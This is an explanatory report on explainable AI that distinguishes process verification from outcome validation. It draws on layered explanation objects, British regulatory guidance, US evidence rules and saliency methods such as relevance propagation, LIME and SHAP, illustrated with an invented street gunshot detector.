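# Separating process verification from outcome validation in explanations of AI decisions

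## Two questions about one decision

People can check two things about an AI system's decision in a particular case. Process verification checks whether the system reached the decision in a correct way, and outcome validation checks whether the decision itself is correct. An explanation can help with either check. In *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018) proposed a layered explanation for this purpose, which is a single explanation made up of distinct claims that can be tested separately.

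The running example is a camera with a microphone above a city street. Software cuts the recording into short clips and passes each one to a detector, a model that scores cases for the presence of something, here a shooting. The score might run from 0 to 1, with a higher score counting as a stronger sign of a shooting. It is not necessarily a probability, since far fewer than ninety of a hundred clips that score 0.9 may show a shooting. The city has set a threshold of 0.8, and any clip that scores above it raises an alarm labeled "shooting" on a police officer's screen. The officer has perhaps half a minute to decide whether to send an armed unit. Sending one puts bystanders at risk if nobody has fired a gun, but holding it back may leave a wounded person without help.

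The officer can ask whether somebody fired a gun. The officer can also ask how the detector arrived at its score, and whether that method is a good way to tell a shooting from everything else that happens in a street. Answering one question does not answer the other, as four invented incidents show.

| | Sound process | Unsound process |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct decision** | A man fires a pistol at a shop door. The score rests on the pistol, the flash and the bang. | A man fires a pistol at a shop door while a patrol car stands at the kerb. The score rests on the car's blue lights. |
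| **Wrong decision** | An actor fires blanks for a film that nobody mentioned to the police. The score rests on the pistol, the flash and the bang. | A patrol car stops beside a broken-down van. The score rests on the car's blue lights. |

The detector could learn to use blue lights if many of the shooting clips in its training data came from cameras that kept recording until the police arrived, because the lights would then accompany the label "shooting". Such a cue is a shortcut, meaning that it goes with the right answer in the training data but has no proper bearing on it. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, mention an image classifier that may mistake a dog for a wolf simply because there is snow in the picture.

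An officer who learns the next morning that the shooting beside the patrol car was real has learned little about how the detector works, and the city will record a correct alert as a success even if the detector was right by luck. The two problems also need different repairs. Retraining on a better mix of clips might fix the shortcut, but it would not prevent the mistake with the film crew if the recording held no sign that the rounds were blanks. A list of film permits on the officer's screen would have caught that mistake.

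Raising no alarm is also a decision, and it is a miss if a shooting occurred. An alarm raised when there was no shooting is a false alarm. A miss can come from a sound process (a bus hid the gunman and drowned out the shot) or an unsound one (the score was low because no patrol car was nearby). Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 turns some misses into alarms and usually adds false alarms, but it doesn't change what the scores are based on.

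### Measuring outcomes and tracing processes

Sensitivity is the share of real events that the detector catches, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If ten shootings happen in front of the city's cameras in a year and the detector catches nine, its sensitivity is 90 per cent. If it raised 45 alarms in that year, its precision is 20 per cent, and an officer who knows nothing else about a new alarm should give it a one-in-five chance of being real. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event is present. Here the event is present in only a handful of clips among many millions, which lowers precision even when the detector rarely errs. All the scoring depends on a reference standard, which is the independent evidence that people take as the truth, such as shell casings or hospital records.

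A detector can score well on all these measures while relying on a shortcut, as long as the shortcut holds in the streets where the city tested it. To examine the process, the officer or the developer needs a trace, the part of an explanation that shows what in the input and in the model produced the decision. For images, this is often a saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most influenced the decision. Preece and colleagues include one for a system that monitors traffic congestion, with red patches over the regions of a street scene that contributed most to the label "congested". That map came from LIME, a program that approximates the model around one decision instead of reading its inner states. A map based on the inner states can look much the same, so Preece and colleagues ask anyone who offers users an approximate map to make clear that it is an approximation.

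A map's appearance therefore does not show its faithfulness, which is how accurately a trace reports what the model did. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In the shooting beside the patrol car, a map that marked the blue lights would be faithful but look odd, while one that marked the pistol would be unfaithful but plausible, and the officer would probably accept it. Preece and colleagues warn that a convincing explanation invites confirmation bias unless it comes with counterfactual cases, in which a change to the input changes the decision. They also warn that a map that highlights nothing meaningful can make users less inclined to trust the system, because its workings seem alien to them.

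The process described by a faithful trace is sound if it is a good way to decide such cases. Relying on blue lights is plainly unsound. Other cues are harder to judge. People run from gunfire, but they also run to catch buses, so a detector that gives weight to running figures uses a relevant but unreliable cue, and two experienced officers may disagree about how much weight it deserves. Process verification therefore takes two steps, testing whether the trace is faithful and then judging whether the process is sound. The test has to come first because an unfaithful trace would lead reviewers to judge the wrong process.

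### Where the distinction comes from

Software engineers were using a similar pair of questions well before the current wave of neural networks. They use verification to answer "am I building the product right?" and validation to answer "am I building the right product?" GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits this wording to a 1984 article by Barry Boehm, an engineer at the American company TRW.

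Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, had already given the reasoning behind the slogan. Boehm argues that an engineer who accepts an arbitrary specification and writes a program that satisfies it has not met the full responsibility of the job, because the program must also do something useful for people. In one of Boehm's examples, a team did "a beautiful job" of structured programming on an order-processing system but spent too little effort on what the whole system should do. The system was less efficient, more error-prone and more frustrating than the cumbersome manual procedure before it. In another, a team built a well-structured real-time program that could not keep up with its users' actual workload.

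Verification needs something to check against. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, describes it as reviews and audits that compare a product's performance with the performance its specification requires. Boehm therefore wanted testable requirements, such as a two-second limit for a certain type of query rather than a demand for "real-time response", which gives a tester nothing to measure.

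A shooting detector has no such specification for its inner workings. Its developers supply labelled clips, and training sets the numbers inside the model. In 2018, Preece and colleagues still considered it an open question how to formally specify the intended behaviour of a deep neural network. Anyone verifying the detector's process has to use a standard from elsewhere, mainly knowledge of what shootings look and sound like, which makes the work much looser than the kind of audit Boehm had in mind.

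The other half of the history comes from AI. Expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s stored specialists' knowledge, in fields such as medicine and geology, as rules that people had written. Developers wanted explanations so that they could test the system and find faulty reasoning, while users wanted grounds for trusting its advice. Preece and colleagues recall that a trace of the program's execution was fairly easy to generate because the program worked with symbols. But developers often found the trace too complex to interpret, and the specialists who were meant to use the system did not recognise its way of reasoning. Researchers then tried to re-engineer the knowledge so that the steps would look familiar to an expert. Beaudouin and colleagues date one such framework, Explainable Expert Systems, to 1991. By then the boom in expert systems was effectively over, and few people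 adopted the approach.

Both needs persist in newer systems. Beaudouin and colleagues describe a semi-autonomous car that does not slow for a cyclist. Engineers who investigate the failure afterwards need a detailed record of how the car made its decisions. At the time, the driver needs only a warning that the car has not recognised the cyclist, so that she can intervene. Neither the record nor the warning would meet both needs.

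Preece and colleagues combined Boehm's distinction between verification and validation with the experience of expert systems. They saw no prospect of getting readable reasoning traces from the activation patterns of a deep neural network's artificial neurons, so they used a division between transparency-based explanations, which draw on a model's inner workings, and post-hoc explanations, which are derived afterward, for instance by finding similar examples in the training data. They associated verification mainly with transparency, because how the system works inside matters for verification. They thought post-hoc explanations were often useful for validation, which concerns what the system does.

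Boehm's two questions were about a whole product. Preece and colleagues wanted an explanation to show that the system "did the thing right" and "did the right thing" in a given case, with a further layer for its behaviour in general. At least for a detector, the standard for the outcome also changed, from whether the product meets a need to whether the detector is correct, which for a shooting alarm means that somebody fired a gun. Five training clips that resemble the new one may help the officer judge what is on the screen, but no explanation that draws only on the model and its training data can establish what happened in the street.

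Preece and colleagues also assigned the questions to groups of people, though they admitted that they risked overgeneralising. They wrote that developers and theorists lean towards verification, and users and ethicists towards validation. The shooting alarm does not fit this division well. An officer with half a minute cannot collect shell casings, so how the detector reached its score is part of the little evidence available on whether the alarm is true. A developer also needs to know which alarms were false to find out what to fix. Preece and colleagues allow one person to belong to several groups, but it seems safer to attach the two questions to the claims in an explanation than to the job titles of its readers.

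### What the two words mean elsewhere

Other writers do not always use "verification" and "validation" in these senses. Harvey Mudd College teaches its software students that the terminology has no standard and that some people say "verification" when they mean validation or testing. SEBoK's *System Verification*, a page in a reference work for systems engineers, traces "verification" to the Latin *verus* ("true"), which may lead readers to think it means checking that the answer is true. But the page uses "verification" for checking that the problem was solved right, and "validation" for checking that it was the right problem to work on.

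Formal definitions can blur the difference further. Slides from UC Irvine use definitions from Boehm's 1984 article, in which verification compares the products of each development phase with the requirements from the previous phase, and validation compares the finished software with the software requirements. Both definitions describe checks against requirements, made at different times, and omit the user's needs, which are central to the slogan. Boehm's 1983 paper drops even the difference in timing and calls for a validation activity in every phase of a project, because errors cost more the later engineers find them. Armstrong (2011), in *Validation*, a conference talk on how the term was losing its distinct meaning, restated the contrast for systems engineers as testing what you were supposed to test against testing the right things.

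Even Preece and colleagues use "verification" inconsistently. They tie it to how a system works, but in the same article they also apply it to standard accuracy tests, which measure how often the system's answers are correct and don't show how it reached them.

From here on, this report uses verification only for checks of the process and validation only for checks of the outcome. Counting how many of the city's alarms were correct and checking a single alarm against witness reports, as an officer might, are both outcome validation, even if an author calls them something else. Asking whether the score depended on the blue lights, and whether it should have, is process verification. Verifiability, despite its name, concerns the outcome, because it means how far an explanation lets a person check whether the answer is correct.

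## What a layered explanation contains

A layered explanation packages the material for both checks together. Preece and colleagues call this package an "explanation object". In programming, an object bundles data with small functions that each return one part of it. A police control room could store such an object with every shooting alarm. The officer on duty would open a still frame and a line of text. A developer investigating the alarm a week later would open the full map of what the detector responded to, and an auditor might go straight to the test results.

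For the street camera, a single layered object has a clear advantage over the more obvious plan of writing a different explanation for each audience, though Preece and colleagues don't argue for the single object at length. If the officer's text and the developer's map come from separate tools, they can be inconsistent without anyone noticing, whereas the parts of one object are supposed to refer to each other. People can also leave most of the object closed. Preece and colleagues warn that a detailed account of a model's workings may overwhelm the recipient, and that more information does not necessarily improve users' performance.

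Earlier work sorted the recipients of explanations into six roles. In the street camera example, the creators are the people who built the detector, the operator is whoever watches the alarm screen, and the executor is the officer who decides to send a unit. A man the unit stops is a decision subject. Passers-by whose faces appear in the training clips are data subjects, and an ombudsman who reviews the incident is an examiner.

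### The three layers

The bottom layer, traceability, contains information derived from the model's internal states, typically a saliency map. It is meant to show that the system "did the thing right". Preece and colleagues include it so that the explanation "isn't entirely a post-hoc rationalisation", a story made up after the decision. They accept that full transparency is realistic only for small models such as shallow decision trees, so they allow methods that show only part of a network's inner activity. For the man who fires a pistol at a shop door, this layer might contain a map with red patches on the gun and the flash, plus a mark on the soundtrack at the moment of the bang.

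The contents don't fully support the claim, because a map can show that the score depended on the pistol but not that relying on the pistol is a sound way to recognise a shooting.

Justification, the second layer, puts the trace into terms a person can follow. It is produced after the decision and may combine text, pictures and sound. It connects features of the input with the output by their meaning, to support the claim that the system "did the right thing". For the shop-door alarm, the text might read "person fires a handgun", with the word "handgun" linked to the red patch on the pistol.

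That pointer is the link to layer 1. Suppose the detector actually responded to the blue lights of a patrol car. A program that writes fluent captions could still produce "person fires a handgun", because a handgun is visible and the label is "shooting". If every phrase has to point to something in the trace, the officer can see that nothing there corresponds to "handgun" and that the stated reason does not match the process. Preece and colleagues require the link but do not specify how to build it or how to measure whether it holds.

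The claim in the top layer, assurance, is that the system "does the right thing". It is in the present tense because it concerns the system's behaviour in general. Preece and colleagues want this layer to link to layer 2 and to refer explicitly to a policy or an ontology (a formal list of a field's concepts and the relations between them). A police force might define a shooting as the firing of a live round in a public place, which excludes film blanks and starting pistols. The layer could then show how the detector behaved on test clips that meet that definition and on clips that don't.

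| Layer | Claim | What the object for a shooting alarm might hold | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Traceability | The system "did the thing right" | A map that marks the pistol, the flash and the bang | Developers and theorists |
| 2. Justification | The system "did the right thing" | The text "person fires a handgun", with pointers into the map | Developers and users |
| 3. Assurance | The system "does the right thing" | The force's definition of a shooting, and test clips of fireworks and patrol cars that raised no alarm | Users and ethicists |

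### A gorilla, a dance and a gunman

The 2018 article illustrates the layers with a wildlife monitoring system that labelled an animal in a photograph "gorilla". Layer 1 is a saliency map over the photograph. Layer 2 names the highlighted parts as features of a gorilla, to show that the system was "right for the right reasons". It can do this if the map highlights the animal's brow and shoulders, but not if it highlights the leaves behind the animal. Layer 3 is a set of pictures of people that the system did not label as gorillas.

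The pictures of people address a risk that the lower layers can't. Even if the animal in the photograph is a gorilla and the map and the annotation are both correct, the system may still label a person a gorilla later. Preece and colleagues use the term "unknown knowns" for matters that lie outside a system's scope but that people elsewhere know about. They include some biases, because narrow training data can leave a model unable to detect a prejudice. Nothing in the model will prompt a developer to check for this insult, so somebody has to recognize it as one and then collect the pictures.

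Preece and colleagues call these pictures counterfactual examples, but they are different pictures, not altered copies of the original. They help show where the system draws the line between gorillas and people, but not what change to this photograph would have changed this decision.

Preece and Cerutti (2019), in *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations*, moved the design to a harder setting, a military coalition that uses a city's own cameras. The partners share sensors they may not know well, and many of the people who act on the results have no technical training. In their example, the software detects a sudden burst of "violent" movement in footage from cameras over a public marketplace. The system then fetches recent sound from microphones there and finds rhythmic chanting. Together, the movement and the chanting point to a harmless dance ritual specific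 to the region. Preece and Cerutti allow that software could identify the dance if it had enough data. They concentrate on the case where it can't and instead alerts an experienced person who knows the local culture to the strange movement and the chanting.

Their traceability layer marks the video and sound features that mattered, including the "violent" motions. The justification layer supports the inference about what the activity means, "assuming that the inference can be made by machine processing". The assurance layer shows that a person or system has considered both harmless and aggressive alternatives, perhaps using a model that outputs a measure of its own uncertainty.

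It is unclear which decision this object explains. The trace belongs to the first reading of the scene, as violence, while the justification belongs to the later reading, as a dance. In the case Preece and Cerutti concentrate on, a person makes the second inference. Under their own condition, layer 2 then has no machine-made contents, and the person would have to write the justification. Layer 3 also differs from the 2018 version. Preece and Cerutti repeat the 2018 definitions almost word for word but leave out the remark that the claim in assurance is made "in more global terms" than in justification. Their example of assurance concerns the possible readings of one scene, while the pictures of people in the gorilla example concern a system's behaviour across many scenes. Both are useful, but a tester would need evidence from one scene to examine the first and a large set of cases to examine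 the second.

A year later, *An Experimentation Platform for Explainable Coalition Situational Understanding* (Barrett-Powell, Furby and colleagues, 2020) presented working software that implements the design. The Situational Understanding Explorer (SUE) is an open-source program that shows sensors and events on a city map. Users can switch the sensor icons between showing type (camera or microphone) and owner (the United States or Britain in the demonstration). Each event appears as two nested circles. The outer circle covers the rough area where the event took place, and the colour shows the degree of belief that something significant to the user is happening, from red for strong through amber and yellow to blue for not significant.

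One of the events is a shooting. Clicking on it opens a frame showing a gunman on the left, highlighted in red, and a person walking past. The highlighting comes from a method called selective relevance, which finds the key moments in both the picture and the sound and determines which of the two counted more towards the detection. Here it selected the picture. An expanded view shows the original frames and a spectrogram (a plot of the sound's frequencies over time) beside versions with the relevant regions in red.

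Barrett-Powell and colleagues explain in a footnote that the sound counted for less because the gunshots in the original video "are heard out-of-context". This justification was written by people. An officer who had only the screen would learn that the detector had relied more on the picture, but not why, and could reasonably worry that the microphone was broken or that nobody had fired.

The red patch also doesn't show what the detector recognised. Barrett-Powell and colleagues attribute the highlights in the later frames to the gunman's movements. But a patch over a moving man is compatible with a detector that has learned to spot guns, one that has learned the posture of a person taking aim, or one that reacts to any abrupt motion. The first two would be reasonable ways to detect a shooting, but the third would also react to harmless movements, such as swatting a wasp. The example shows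 layer 1 but has no counterpart to the gorilla annotations or the pictures of people, so it doesn't help a user choose between these readings.

SUE does better with what Barrett-Powell and colleagues call complex events, which combine several simple ones across time and space. Neural networks detect the simple events, and a separate program applies explicit rules to them, so the platform can display the reasoning in symbols. A companion paper, *Towards human-agent knowledge fusion (HAKF) in support of distributed coalition teams* (Braines, Cerutti and colleagues, 2020), shows a user defining an improvised explosive device ("IED") event from simple sounds such as an explosion and a siren, with limits on when and where they occur. This restores some of the readable chain of steps that developers had with the old expert systems. But the chain starts from the networks' labels, so if a network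 mistakes a slammed skip lid for an explosion, the conclusion will be false even if every rule is applied correctly.

Those labels can be odd. The activity recogniser that Braines and colleagues describe learned from a general collection of human actions, and it often labels activity on their nightclub camera as "shotput" or "hammer throw". They say retraining would give a better system, but a fast-moving operation leaves no time for it. Their software therefore lets the person setting up the system mark the two labels as regular background, so that later stages ignore them. This probably removes a lot of nuisance alerts, but it could also hide a real assault if the network labelled a man swinging a bottle as a hammer thrower. A trace that covered only the network would miss the cause of that failure, because a setting chosen by a person suppressed the alert. Layer 1 would have to record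 such settings as well.

### Reasons for a decision and proof that it is correct

According to Barrett-Powell and colleagues, the layers are meant to give distinct kinds of information for verification, "that the decision was reached in the correct way", and for validation, "that it's the correct decision". Layer 1 fits this description of verification reasonably well, although somebody still has to judge the trace. Layer 2 provides less than validation in this sense requires.

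The false alarm over the film crew's blanks shows the gap between a sound explanation and a correct decision. The map correctly marks the pistol, the flash and the bang. The text reads "person fires a handgun", and every phrase is true and points to the right patch. An officer could inspect both layers and find no fault, yet there was no shooting in the sense that matters to the police. Layer 2 contains the reasons for calling the scene a shooting, and good reasons can lead to a false conclusion. The gorilla example has the same limit, because "right for the right reasons" assumes that the answer is right, and the annotation is meant to support the reasons.

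Barrett-Powell and colleagues speak of information "relating to" validation, which on a more generous reading can include reasons. If the text reads "person fires a handgun" and the officer sees a man holding an umbrella, the officer can tell within seconds that the decision was wrong. When reasons name visible things, people can compare them with the scene. Such reasons are much more useful for finding errors that show in the recording than for ruling out errors that don't.

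In the marketplace, new evidence from a second sensor and a person who recognised the dance overturned the first reading. For a film crew, the new evidence would be a permit. The original detector's trace contains none of this. The three-layer design has no obvious place for such evidence, although a developer could add one.

Layer 1 can look complete even when it lacks its defining feature, a connection to the model's internal states. The 2018 article's one sample saliency map, of a congested street, came from LIME. A footnote acknowledges that LIME does not meet the article's own definition of a transparency-based method and says the map is included only to show what a saliency map looks like. If a developer used a LIME map as layer 1, the explanation would look complete, but the justification above the map would refer to an approximation. SUE's highlighting meets the definition because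 it builds on a method that passes relevance back through the network from the output to the input.

When SUE appeared, it was not yet known whether layered explanations help people. The two demonstrations that used the platform included real sensor data from earlier live exercises and tested whether the parts would work together. Barrett-Powell and colleagues left for future work the experiments with human participants that would measure how useful layered explanations are in newly formed coalition teams. Braines and colleagues were planning two exercises for their wider system but had not yet settled the measures or the comparison groups. In one, a large group of online workers would carry out simple collaborative tasks while the software recorded their behaviour. The other would bring together a smaller group of specialists, such as open-source intelligence analysts, and survey them afterwards.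 The 2020 papers are therefore evidence that engineers can build parts of a layered explanation, but not that an officer decides better with one.

### Process and outcome in British guidance

Regulators have divided explanations differently. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute. The guidance dates from May 2020 and is not a statutory code of practice, according to *Explaining Decisions Made With AI*, a workbook that summarises it (Leslie and Briggs, 2021). It is mainly for organisations that have to justify a decision to the person affected, who is the decision subject in Preece and colleagues' list of roles.

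The guidance names six types of explanation: rationale, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It splits each into a process-based and an outcome-based part. This split differs from the one between verification and validation, although the names suggest a match. In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a process-based explanation demonstrates "good governance processes and best practices" throughout the design and use of the system. An outcome-based explanation clarifies the result of a particular decision, including the reasoning behind it.

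"Process" here means what the organisation did, while "outcome" includes how the model arrived at its score. Suppose police stop a man after a shooting alarm, and the force follows the guidance when it explains its actions to him.

| What the force tells him | What it helps him check | Where the guidance puts it |
|---|---|---|
| The score rested on a patrol car's lights | The process | Outcome-based (rationale) |
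| The detector's overall accuracy when the force tested it | The outcome, for alarms in general | Process-based (safety and performance) |
| Where the training clips came from | Background to the process | Process-based (data) |
| Whom to ask for a human review | Neither directly | Outcome-based (responsibility) |

For the first two rows, the guidance's labels are the reverse of what a reader of Preece and colleagues would expect. The guidance doesn't apply the labels strictly, either. It counts the overall accuracy rate as process-based but puts cross-validation results, which come from testing a model on data held back from its training, in the outcome-based part. It treats checks of a system against its formal specification as outcome-based under rationale and process-based under safety. One of its examples wrongly suggests maximising precision to reduce false negatives. A force that raised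 its threshold to improve precision would usually miss more shootings.

It is sensible for a regulator to draw the line this way, because a man stopped by the police wants to know both why the system picked him out and whether the people who run it were careful. The guidance provides one kind of explanation for each question, but neither lets him check whether the alarm was true. The ICO acknowledges that an organisation "may not be able to guarantee accuracy at an individual level" and asks it to offer assurance that the system operated reliably, securely and robustly for that decision. A system that meets this standard can still raise a false alarm, for example by mistaking a film set for a crime.

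### Process and accuracy in American courts

Courts face the question when one side wants to use a machine's output as evidence. A prosecutor might offer the detector's log to prove that somebody fired a gun at 22.40. The prosecutor must first authenticate the log, which means showing that it is what the prosecutor says it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9), one way to authenticate the output of a process or system is to describe the process and show that it produces an accurate result.

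The rule thus has a process half and an outcome half, but neither is about the particular alarm. A technician could describe how the camera, the microphone and the software work together and then present the city's test results. That description needs no trace of what drove the score at 22.40, and the test results concern what the system generally does, so they are closest to layer 3. The standard of proof is also low, since a party generally needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is authentic. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay from the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the complaint that the wording confuses authentication with reliability, and considers what would follow from abolishing the rule. It reports that an October 2025 memo for the committee that drafts the evidence rules warned of possible unintended consequences for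 simple machine-generated evidence if the rule were abolished.

Reliability falls under a separate rule, 702, which covers expert witnesses and any AI tools they rely on. The difficulty arises when no expert testifies. In an abstract reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. The drafting committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold machine output to the expert standard if a party offered it without an expert.

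*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the latest text, which the committee revised after public comment. The evidence must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. The last requirement covers the individual decision, which 901(b)(9) leaves out, and meeting 901(b)(9) alone would not be enough. Ordinarily the party offering the evidence would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof.

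The draft note that accompanies the rule says that when nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should usually find that the party has not established a reliable method. But an expert may still be able to establish reliability by showing how developers trained the machine and that it has a low error rate, for example through validation studies. A city that could not trace any of its alarms might therefore still get its log admitted because of its test results. A detector that relied on the blue lights of patrol cars could pass this way if those lights were as good a sign of shootings in the test clips as in training. The note offers some protection against this, because under it the judge also considers whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it.

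Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Furman reports that most commenters found the original term "machine-generated" too broad, and that they disagreed over whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert. Some thought the problem had not yet arisen, but many, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, thought it was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to advance the rule and held the revised text for its autumn meeting, where technology experts were to examine it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), no version could take effect for more than three years.

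In June, the committee that supervises the drafters agreed to take no action for now. A symposium was then scheduled for October, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission to the drafters, describes the symposium's purpose as deciding whether the rule is necessary at all. Bellin's abstract, which appeared on Solum's blog that month, treats the original proposal as having been defeated by the public comment period. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* is almost as pessimistic about the judiciary's AI rules in general, describing officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

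## How the process layer is produced

Methods for making a trace differ mainly in how much access to the detector they require. A developer who can see the numbers inside a neural network can follow a score back to the pixels. A city that has bought a detector whose internals it cannot inspect can only feed it altered clips and see how the score changes.

### Following the score back through the network

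A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights set during training, adds up the products and passes on the sum, usually after replacing a negative sum with zero. The last layer gives the score. Relevance propagation works backward from that score, dividing it among the neurons of the layer below, then dividing each neuron's share among its inputs, until every pixel has a share. Sebastian Bach and colleagues published rules for this in 2015 under the name layer-wise relevance propagation.

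The simplest rule gives each input a share in proportion to what it added to the neuron's sum:

relevance of an input = (input × weight ÷ sum of all the input × weight products) × relevance of the neuron

Take a neuron with three inputs and an output of 2, and suppose that its relevance is also 2.

| Input | Weight | Input × weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
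| 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| | | Sum: 2 | Sum: 2 |

The first input raised the output and the second lowered it. The relevances add up to 2, the amount the neuron received from the layer above, so no relevance is lost or added on the way back. If the neuron had received only 1 unit, the shares would have been 1.5, −0.5 and 0.

The third input has the largest weight but no relevance, because its value was 0. If it had been 1, the sum would have risen from 2 to 5. A relevance map shows what the detector responded to in this clip, but omits anything absent from the clip that would have changed the response.

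The simple rule also gives extreme values when contributions nearly cancel. If 2 units of relevance reach a neuron whose contributions are 3 and −2.9, the shares are 60 and −58. Developers therefore use modified rules. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (Hiley, Taylor and colleagues, 2019) uses one that divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions, with a multiplier for each group. With multipliers of 2 and 1, the relevances for the neuron in the table are 4, −2 and 0. With 1 and 0, they are 2, 0 and 0. Both sets add up to 2 and describe the same neuron, so the finished map depends on the developer's choice of rule as well as on the network.

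### Movement, background and sound

The street camera's detector processes video. Networks of the kind Hiley and colleagues studied take a block of frames, here sixteen, and treat time as a third dimension alongside height and width. Relevance propagation works on such a block without changes, but a red patch on a man's arm may be due to the arm's shape or its upward swing.

In 2019, Hiley and colleagues tried to separate the relevance due to movement from the rest. They made the usual map for a clip. Then they repeated single frames to make motionless clips of the same length, and mapped those for the same activity. Subtracting a motionless clip's map from the original gave an estimate of how much relevance came from movement. For a man doing pull-ups, this relevance was mainly on his head and the core of his body, at the top and bottom of the exercise. The metal frame, the background and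 a watermark had negative values.

A frozen clip is unlike anything the network saw in training. When the network classified frozen frames from the pull-up clip, it labelled them "wall push-ups", "golf swing" and "clean and jerk". Hiley, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Motion Relevance for Activity Recognition in Video Deep Learning Models*, accept that such maps are not truly faithful to the model. The method also gets slower with each added frame.

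Their replacement, selective relevance, filters the relevance map rather than the video. Suppose a pixel on a shop sign has a relevance of 0.4 in every frame, while the relevance of a pixel beside the gunman goes from 0 to 0.6 as he raises his arm. A Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in pictures, runs along the time axis and measures how sharply each pixel's relevance changes. The user sets a threshold in standard deviations. The program keeps the original relevance wherever the change exceeds the threshold and blanks everything else, so in this example it removes the sign but keeps the arm. Filtering the video would have picked out anything that moved, including a bus that had no influence on the score.

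Hiley and colleagues tested the filter on 1,010 videos from UCF-101, a collection of short clips of human activities, using a network that classified 74 per cent of its test data correctly. In maps made by relevance propagation, the filter raised the share of marked pixels that lay on something moving from 28 to 41 per cent. Only about a tenth of the total relevance remained after filtering. They concluded that the network relied heavily on static context, such as trees and water, and made little use of movement.

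The direction of that finding is probably right, but the size is uncertain. The threshold was four standard deviations, and more would have passed a lower one. With Grad-CAM, a method that marks broad regions, under 3 per cent passed, but in this network Grad-CAM distinguishes only two time steps of eight frames each, so its maps could hardly change over time. With Guided Grad-CAM, a finer version, 37 per cent passed.

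The filter can also mislabel what it keeps. A network that recognises a pistol only by its shape will still produce relevance that changes from frame to frame, because the pistol moves across the picture.

For process verification, the part of the map that the filter removes matters at least as much as the part it keeps. If the shooting detector relied on the bodywork of a parked patrol car, selective relevance would remove the car from the map and leave the gunman's arm, though the car's flashing lights might remain. Hiley and colleagues count the removal of background objects as a success for interpretability, which is fair if the user wants to know about movement. A developer looking for shortcuts also needs the unfiltered map. Producing both maps takes almost no extra time, since the filter adds about a millisecond at most.

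Two more papers from the same group deal with sound. Hiley, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Multimodal Activity Recognition for Interpretable Coalition Situational Understanding*, extend the filter to networks that take both video and audio. Taylor, Hiley and colleagues (2020), in *VADR*, separate the explanation by source to find out whether the picture or the sound contributed more to a decision. Relevance propagation allows this comparison because it divides a single score among all the inputs. If 70 per cent of the relevance falls on the frames and 30 per cent on the soundtrack, the picture contributed more. The SUE platform used this technique to select the picture as the explanation for its shooting alarm.

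### Changing the input and watching the score

Unlike relevance propagation, LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, needs only the detector's scores and not the network's weights. To explain a decision about a still frame, it cuts the picture into patches and makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the detector on every copy and then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, that predicts the score from which patches are visible. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. LIME then presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

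Here are invented results for two detectors and two patches, one covering a pistol and the other a patrol car's blue lights.

| Pistol visible | Lights visible | Score of detector A | Score of detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| No | No | 0.25 | 0.10 |

A weighted sum fits detector A perfectly. It starts at 0.25 and adds 0.05 for the pistol and 0.60 for the lights, so a developer would see at once that the lights matter most. Detector B gives a high score if either object is visible, and no weighted sum can reproduce that. If all four copies count equally, the best fit starts at 0.30 and adds 0.40 for each object. It predicts 1.1 for the original picture, although the scale ends at 1, and 0.7 without the pistol, which is below the city's threshold of 0.8. An officer who relied on it would think the alarm depended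 on the pistol, when the lights alone would have set it off.

LIME has other weaknesses. A street scene with grey holes in it is as unlike a network's training data as a frozen clip is. Two runs can give different maps because they use different random copies of the image, and when one patch covers both a hand and a pistol, LIME can't show which mattered. Its main advantage is that it works on a detector even if the maker discloses nothing.

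SHAP, a related method, credits each feature with its average effect on the score across all possible orders of adding the features. For detector B, the pistol adds 0.8 if it comes first and nothing if the lights are already there, so it gets 0.4, and so do the lights. Together with the starting score of 0.1, the credits add up to 0.9. This corrects the total, but the credits still don't show that either object alone would have been enough.

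*CyTReX* (Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu, 2026) applies SHAP to a detector of cyberattacks on the networks that connect solar panels, batteries and similar equipment to the grid. It also derives short decision rules that imitate the detector, and checks how far the rules and SHAP pick out the same features. It then multiplies the detector's confidence by 0.5 + 0.5V, where V runs from 0 to 1 and depends on this agreement and on the quality of the rules. With a V of 0.6, a confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.72.

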